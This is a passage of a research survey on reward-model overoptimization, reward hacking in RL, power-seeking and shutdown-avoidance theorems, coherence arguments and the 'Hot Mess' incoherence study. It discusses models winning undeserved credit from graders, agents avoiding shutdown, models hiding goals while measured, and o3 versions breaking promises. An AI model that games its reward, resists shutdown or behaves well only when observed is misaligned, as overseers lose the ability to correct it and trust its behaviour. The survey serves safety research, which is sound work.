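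A second test used 256 answers to each mathematics problem. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. Without the question, one model's accuracy peaked at only four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. These results suggest that the strong regime is an exception at the amounts of search people commonly use, but they provide little evidence about searches a million times larger.

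Gui and colleagues also showed that designers can sometimes find a safe stopping point by experiment. They used half of the marked answers to choose a cap on n and the other half to check it, and the cap helped where the first half had revealed a problem. This requires a reliable way to mark answers, which exists for programming exercises but not for most of what people ask AI to do.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

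The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This "gold" model compared pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

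The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method of optimization. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

best of n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best of n after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

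The formulas imply very different margins of safety for the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best n were 1,000, the whole gain would be gone only at about 50 billion candidates, which no developer would generate for one answer. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700. A developer could easily overshoot by that much, although the calculation assumes that the formula still holds so far past the peak.

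KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same proxy score, partly because training also changes the model in ways unrelated to the reward. It also reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A designer who wants to limit optimization strength therefore can't apply a safe KL value from one method to another.

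Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, so they also think the errors depend on quality. They acknowledge, however, that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may simply have had heavier tails.

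Retraining the proxy on fresh data should postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers split the optimization into k rounds and trained a new proxy before each one, the final gain would increase by β · d · log k under their second formula. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction.

### Whether larger policies overoptimize more

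If more capable systems are better at exploiting a proxy, the gold score should peak earlier for a larger language model. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but the two models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against a simple version of the claim that capability moves a system toward maximal optimization, though the evidence comes from only two model sizes, both very small by current standards.

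Newer results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that were trained to answer medical questions. During training, a weak model graded their answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of three much stronger models checked its grades. The panel scored the larger models higher. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three models, so the larger models were about as good as the smaller ones at winning undeserved credit.

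Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using another language model to judge which of two drafts was better. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the largest writer reached the highest quality but peaked after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about 320 steps, and the smaller ones at about 460, near the end of the run. When the judge answered immediately, larger writers reached higher quality without this early decline.

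Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this explanation. An early peak also does not mean a worse system, because the largest writer was the best if training stopped in time. Together these studies suggest that a policy's size is separate from the optimization pressure on it. Making a model larger does not automatically move it further along the curve, but with some judges a larger model may reach the same point in fewer steps.

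### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the turning point depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If people have compared M pairs of responses and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest possible gain in true value grows roughly as

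√(min(log M, K))

This bound comes from a simple model in which the true values of responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given question. The bound is the lower of two limits. First, a KL divergence of K cannot raise the average of a normal distribution by more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the question, and even the best of these is expected to beat the average by no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to this bound with well-chosen comparisons.

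To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. They then gave each proxy 128 new questions, with 8,192 candidate answers per question, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

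For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks as M rose from 600 to 300,000, while √M explained 80% and M explained 57%. The fit was nearly as good for larger proxies and for a method that reweights candidates by the exponential formula for P. It was a little worse, at about 95%, when added noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

There is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the law. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's data were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

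Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in line with log(pM). If K is smaller, developers leave some of the information in the data unused, and if it is larger, they risk optimizing against errors. For best of n, ten times as much data would justify between about three and ten times as many candidates, depending on which of the paper's two bounds one uses. Developers can use this advice to adjust a budget as data accumulate, but not to set the first budget, since nobody knows p for a real task.

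The law also doesn't predict a decline. In the model behind it, an ideal proxy never overrates responses it has no information about, so making K too large brings no further gain but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold score against n for four amounts of data, but they fitted the law only to the height of each peak, so the fits don't show how quickly quality falls beyond it. The formulas of Gao and colleagues are still the better guide to that rate of decline.

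### What the curves mean for the dispute

Goodhart failures do not require maximal optimization. Gao and colleagues produced them with ordinary training methods and language models that were weak even in 2022. But they observed a gradual loss of quality, often after a substantial gain, rather than a catastrophe like the flooded workshop, and a developer watching the gold score could have stopped in time.

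The mathematics partly supports Yudkowsky's side, since a proxy can pass every test at n = 100 and fail at n = 10,000. But it also shows that strong optimization of an imperfect proxy can be harmless. Anyone who predicts disaster at the limit must therefore assume something about the proxy's errors, such as that a capable system will find inputs that break the proxy completely. Gao and colleagues left this possibility out because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their laws might fail once models could.

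The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to measure and limit optimization, because quality follows smooth curves as optimization increases. With more data or a larger proxy, the peak comes after more optimization, by a fairly predictable amount. But outside the laboratory, there is no gold model for locating that peak.

Using a model in place of people also probably makes the curves look too favourable. The gold score measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. When a proxy learns from people, their judgments can also differ from what they want, for instance when they prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. A gold model and a proxy may also share blind spots, particularly if they come from the same family, and optimization that exploits a shared blind spot raises both scores.

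Raychev and colleagues trained a gold model on readers' votes on stories, and it matched 79% of those votes. In one training run, 94% of the writing model's stories began with the same line when its score from the gold model peaked. A reader might not mind this in a single story but would after ten. The researchers also used a second, larger model to compare the best stories produced with the two kinds of judge. It chose the gold model's top-rated stories in only 42 of 80 cases, hardly better than chance.

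## What theorems about ideal agents prove about trained ones

Experiments can only show what happens when today's models optimize flawed proxies, so theorists have tried to prove what more capable optimizers would do. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent able to maximize a fixed proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains a great deal of information about what its designers want. Other theorems state that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute whether the assumptions fit any system that people are likely to train.

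### Two baselines and a threshold

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with the maximization of an uninformed reward function. An uninformed policy is a way of behaving that reflects no information about the environment or about what the designers want, such as the behavior of a neural network with random weights. An uninformed reward function reflects no such information either, but the agent maximizing it is fully capable and knows the environment. In their example, a humanoid robot with random weights falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random scoring of camera images would bring about whatever scenes scored highest, and these might look nothing like the present world.

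Let V₀ be the highest expected true reward of any uninformed policy. Let q be the expected true reward from maximizing the best uninformed reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where q is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They place a safety threshold V† between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic, so the word covers a wide range of results. If V† equals V₀, it includes a system only slightly worse than the robot on the floor. They assume the gap between q and V₀, which the robot example illustrates but does not prove.

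### How much a safe proxy has to contain

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL(V† ‖ q)

The KL term is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q. The number a is the greatest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The information in a proxy cannot exceed the length in bits of the message from which the agent builds it, such as a dataset of people's choices. If the proxy contains less information than the minimum, an agent that maximizes it will on average fall below the threshold.

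Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a random label from 1 to 10. The environment permits only outcomes with one particular label. The designers don't know which label when they write the proxy, but the agent finds out and then picks the permitted outcome with the highest proxy score.

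The designers therefore have to get ten favourites right, one for each label. With no information, each favourite has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits, and because rewards are independent, information about one label's outcomes doesn't help with another's. Ten labels therefore need at least 23 bits, and a billion labels would need 2.3 billion. A random policy does better than a random outcome in this case only because Marklund and colleagues assume that a larger share of policies than of outcomes is safe.

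The minimum varies enormously with the two factors. In this table V† is 0.5 throughout.

| q | Greatest attainability | KL term | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 2.3 bits | 23 bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 10 | 9.0 bits | 90 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 bits | 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) |
| 2^(−16 trillion) | 1 in a billion | 8 trillion bits | 8 × 10^21 bits (a billion terabytes) |

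Designers could supply 23 bits by answering 23 yes-or-no questions. Even 290 megabytes may be within reach, since developers train language models on terabytes of text, which reveals a good deal about what people want. A proxy that meets the minimum could still be unsafe, but the theorem gives no reason to think one is impossible to write.

By Marklund and colleagues' own analysis, the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on the share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, however long each outcome's description is. Yet for a coding agent they suggest a scale of a billion terabytes, which would be impossible to specify. They say that describing a single outcome, meaning the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to list millions or billions of outcomes in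 case the first ones proved unattainable. That estimate is based on the length of the descriptions, which does not determine how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome.

The KL term reaches a terabyte only if q is about 2^(−16 trillion). A q that small is not absurd if outcomes are arbitrary strings of data, because nearly all such strings are noise. But one short sentence is enough to specify that noise is worthless. The theorem rules out such a short description because it treats the reward of each outcome as independent of all the others.

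### What happens if outcomes resemble one another

Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, and only the rewards of different cells are independent. The same formula then holds, with the attainability of a cell replacing that of an outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps very little. If the environment is deterministic and either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are, then a cell is no more attainable than its members, and the multiplier may still be a billion.

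That conclusion depends on similar outcomes being attainable together. Suppose instead that a cell contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a billion, independently of the rest. At least one is then attainable 63% of the time. The multiplier falls from a billion to 1.6, and with q = 0.01 the minimum is under four bits.

Real environments probably lie between these extremes, but the second is closer for many of the details in a coding agent's future. Two futures in which users word a request slightly differently are about equally good, and an agent that can't control the wording can reach only one of them. The designers don't need a separate plan for each. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work, and until someone provides it, the astronomical figures are conjecture.

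### The agent in the theorem and the agent in use

The theorem's agent knows the environment exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. No trained system does either. This difference matters a great deal to a forecaster, but not to a designer applying the omnipotence test, which concerns just such an ideal agent. Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but that claim is about objectives, not the systems trained on them. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the network, and that the frozen network does not explicitly optimize the objective when it is used. They leave open when such a network would behave as if it did.

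Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed. This is often true within a training run, but developers revise their proxies between runs. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that keeps learning what people want by receiving feedback on its actions, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and observing the world. The theorem doesn't cover that agent, because it limits only the information the proxy contains before the agent learns about its environment. The theorem also assumes that the proxy scores outcomes, so it doesn't cover an objective that rewards imitating people's actions.

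### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under limited optimization pressure whose base policy chooses evenly among the best uninformed policies. If some of these policies are sometimes better than others, then for any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and a λ above zero at which the agent does better than V₀.

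The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, where η is small and positive. At λ = 0, the true value rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the policies in the base. That rate is positive if the policies differ at all in true value, so a slight push toward the proxy increases true value.

The improvement can be tiny. Two policies might look equally good in advance, though one leads to an outcome worth 1 and the other to an outcome worth 0. If η is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the policy with the higher proxy score is the better one only 50.3% of the time. A weaker preference for high scores would improve on chance by even less.

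Goldilocks' Law also gives a designer no way to find a good λ, which still requires the kind of measurement that Gao and colleagues made. The law does not apply to every proxy either, because the proxy in the proof has errors unrelated to the true reward. If a proxy systematically overrates bad policies, there may be no λ above zero that helps. Developers also start from a language model, which is far from uninformed. The theorem does support the third group in the dispute on the narrow point that a proxy too poor to maximize can still be useful.

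### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner worked on theorems about power before he wrote his essays against treating trained systems as maximizers. The theorems concern instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form.

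Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and gets a reward for each state it visits. They define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two others and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

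The theorems are about how many goals favour each choice. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and dying gets the highest value in only two. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that maximize their average reward over time. Any reward function can be rearranged by changing which states get which rewards. If the agent could settle in some state other than a given terminal state, at least as many of these rearrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour that terminal state. Models of AI agents often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

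Turner and colleagues acknowledged that this result covers only optimal policies, and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledged that designers do not choose rewards at random, although they thought a reward function without bad incentives might still be hard to find.

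### Power without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. They replaced optimality with retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever a setting of its parameters leads to death, some rearrangement of that setting leads to survival. Suppose every setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two such settings share any of these rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

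Many procedures meet this condition. One that picks among the three Pac-Man endings at random meets it and survives two times out of three, although it has no goals and compares no outcomes. A procedure that always dies does not meet it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore don't need to assume argmax, but their result is correspondingly modest. A tendency to seek power, in their sense, is a fact about how many settings lead to a given outcome, and it doesn't imply anything about how hard the system would work to reach that outcome.

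Turner and Tadepalli connect retargetability with capability using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was long difficult for AI systems. The learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it leave. A more capable algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and earn points for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies beyond it. If keys are worth more than swords, the agent may stay where it is, but if the designers swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful algorithm is one that people can direct to many tasks.

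This makes capability relevant to the dispute even if systems do not approach argmax. A system that cannot resist shutdown under any training reward would, with enough skill, resist it under some rewards. The theorem does not establish how often developers would choose those rewards. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results should cause no concern, such as an agent whose goals match human interests or one whose designers can retarget only its immediate actions.

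### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals, so a count of all possible goals may mean little for a trained agent. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals compatible with training, meaning those under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. It then places the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

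The argument works because training does not constrain the rewards a goal assigns to states the agent never visited. Suppose a goal compatible with training favours shutdown. Swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another compatible goal, which favours avoiding shutdown. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99. The argument also requires the agent to care enough about the future for repeated visits to outweigh a single one.

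Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative, which matters because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If every state gives a reward between -2 and -1 per visit, and the agent discounts each later step by less than half, then every rearrangement of the rewards favours shutting down immediately. So the result depends partly on whether the rewards for continuing are positive or negative.

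The more important assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones, and that every state the new situation leads to, including shutdown, is new to the agent. Together these imply that nothing the agent learned in training affects how it values shutdown. Real networks do apply what they learned to new situations, though not always correctly. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of an agent that learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The agent failed because it followed a simple pattern from its training, not a goal picked at random.

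Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the rewards of different outcomes, or different cells, as independent. In both families of theorem, the alarming numbers come largely from assuming that information about some situations reveals nothing about others. Critics of argmax have therefore targeted the less important assumption, at least in the power-seeking theorems, since Turner and Tadepalli dropped optimality and still reached the same conclusion. Defenders need evidence that trained systems generalize badly in the situations that matter, and counting possible goals cannot provide it.

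### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges the counting by asking what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. Suppose an agent that maximizes its average reward can either shut down or settle in one of three other states. One rearrangement in four favours shutdown. If designers replace shutdown with 97 dream states, 97% of the rearrangements favour Dreamland.

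Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If counting states predicts behaviour, designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states doesn't predict what it will do, and the fact that shutdown is a single state proves little. The second answer is surely right. It shows that the theorems' percentages depend on how finely the theorist divides up the world, though it doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown.

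His other objections concern what the count means. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The theorems could still be worrying if an agent that accepts shutdown might easily have had different values, but someone would have to show that a small change in training tends to produce a rearrangement. Swapping the values an agent places on death and a cherry, for example, would be a drastic change in its mind, even though the swap is mathematically simple.

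Thorstad also argues that the larger argument needs to show more than resistance to shutdown. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, one must show that agents would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it. This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorems to human extinction. But resistance to shutdown would itself be a serious problem, because designers rely on being able to stop and correct a system whose goals turn out to be flawed.

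He doubts that training will produce goals as crude as those in the usual examples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands the objection, but weak evidence about how a capable system would act. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 often broke a promise they had just made.

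### Random desires and near-absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are randomly selected and asks what follows from ordinary decision theory. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its desires. The second bias supports Bostrom. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that disempowering humans would help the agent do this, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

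These biases can conflict. In reply to commenters on a draft, Gallow explained that an early move toward power opens up more plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best. But those plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. If he is right, how strongly an agent tends to seek power depends on the details of its situation, even when its desires are random.

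*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence. It accepts that the thesis often predicts little, because in many situations no option gives the agent clearly more power than another. But it argues that the thesis predicts more if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That would make the theorems a poor guide to current systems but a better one to far more capable systems, which is close to what defenders of the ideal have always said. The paper does not claim to show that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

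### Turner's own doubts

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the original theorems. He still considered the technical claims correct but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because he thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. His 2022 essay on reward had tried to correct that picture.

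The note adds that the later work with Tadepalli moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. That work treats reward as one setting of a training process, and its theorem concerns the behaviour that training produces. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a capable trained agent may pursue goals of its own and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If that is right, retargetability can hold despite Turner's doubts about reward. But the rewards developers use are a small, carefully chosen sample of the possible ones, and the theorem counts all possible rewards equally.

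## Whether more capable models behave more like ideal optimizers

Defenders of the argmax ideal expect systems to get closer to it as they become more capable, mainly because of Arbital's argument that strong optimization removes inconsistencies that hinder an agent's goals. Some critics reply that an agent could be perfectly consistent without pursuing anything dangerous. Researchers have begun to measure whether larger models are more consistent, and their results differ mainly because they measure different things.

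### What coherence leaves open

Rohin Shah argues that coherence alone can't imply that an AI will seek power, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The coherence theorems therefore don't rule out any behaviour, including harmless behaviour like twitching. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agrees.

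The traveller who pays for taxis in a circle seems irrational only if we assume that they care about where they are and not about the journey. Someone who flies to Paris and back also pays to return to where they started, and the airline hasn't cheated them. A theorist could rule out this explanation by allowing only preferences about the state of the world at a given moment. But that would also exclude ordinary goals, such as playing a song from beginning to end, and no theorem requires preferences to be restricted in this way.

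*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the argument. It denies that any theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, an agent that cannot rank two jobs at all might still avoid losses by never accepting a job worse than one it has already turned down.

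Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that forecasters also want to know which behaviours it makes more likely. An agent whose behaviour looks coherent may still have conflicting preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

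An AI assistant could have a similar conflict. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up the mornings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what used to cost $5. Some utility function makes this exact sequence ideal. But if the assistant's only goals are for its user to have a gym and some money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. So do its makers, and a rival assistant that didn't waste the dollar might replace it.

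Grace expects such corrections to make an agent less wasteful, and so more effective at pursuing its goals, but otherwise to change it little. For example, an agent that would trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones would probably settle on a rate of about twelve, rather than start to value something unrelated, such as twitching.

No one knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions for the pressure to have any effect. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make it a priority, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans still make the inconsistent choices between a certain $1 million and a likely $5 million, even though the pressure could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of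 years.

Even an agent that removes its inconsistencies need not end up with a single goal. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) argues that animals and trained networks lack "strong coherence", meaning something close to argmax on one fixed utility function. It describes their values as closer to tendencies that particular situations trigger, as in Turner's account. One commenter expected such tendencies to stop interfering with each other over time without merging into a global objective. Another replied that agents of this kind could still build a strict maximizer, because one can always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans.

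Shah's objection defeats the claim that mathematics alone makes capable AI goal-directed. Grace's answer leaves a tendency whose strength only experiments can measure.

### Bias and variance in the Hot Mess study

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities (AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions), five others ranked them by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence.

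Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein among the authors. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers vary around the typical one. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its typical answer is always right and every error is a departure from it.

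Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, attempted 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and responded to safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

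The clearest finding was that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers also reduced it, since variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

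The effect of size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the networks that imitated an optimizer, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so the larger ones had improved more at identifying the goal than at reaching it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that gets distracted by French poetry while trying to run a nuclear power plant.

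This conclusion does not extend to flawed objectives. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate where objectives are poor, because the other errors shrink as models improve. The agent that loosens an electricity grid's safety thresholds would fail because of this second part, so the study provides little evidence for Yudkowsky's critics when the objective is a flawed proxy.

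### What the measure leaves out

Bias in this study is a distance from the correct answer and does not show that the model has a goal of its own. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the smallest networks in the optimizer experiment missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different goal. The same is true of a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong. RobertM adds that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly errs.

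Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be relatively good news, since it would probably not pursue the same wrong goal from one occasion to the next. He also expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they are trained to produce, and says the study concerns only what their remaining failures will look like. Here he concedes much of what defenders of the ideal-optimizer assumption need, because a system that optimizes its training target well will also exploit the flaws in that target.

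The two also disagree about a model that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein says its failures would appear as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM thinks it would seem friendly while anyone was measuring it. If it behaves well throughout a test, the test can't reveal the bias Sohl-Dickstein expects.

A commenter on RobertM's essay defended the measure on different grounds, arguing that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail the same way each time, because it knows which action serves that goal best. The commenter therefore considered inconsistent failures evidence against such a goal, but extremely weak evidence. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random, so varied behaviour isn't always a sign of confusion.

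Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem in the arithmetic. When a model answers with a single letter, its error-incoherence on a question is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − g)

where m is the share of answers that match the model's most common one, and g is the share that are correct. If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the result is 1, however rarely the model strays. Graham and colleagues ran the study's own code on four invented sets of nine answers. The last column of the table follows from the counts.

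| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence | Answers that differ from the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 67% |

The models in the first two rows vary their answers equally often, but the one that is usually right scores eight times as high. Hägele and colleagues also tried a version of the measure that uses squared errors instead of logarithms, which would change these two scores only slightly, to 0.89 and 0.11.

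A larger model can therefore appear less coherent while varying less in its answers. Suppose a small model gets five of ten questions wrong every time and the other five right 80% of the time. If it answers each question once, it makes six errors on average, one of which is a departure from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 0.17. A larger model gets one question wrong every time and the other nine right 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 9% of cases instead of 10%, but these departures make up 0.9 of its 1.9 errors on average, so its error-incoherence is 0.47.

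Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's data on the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. The result was the same for the science questions.

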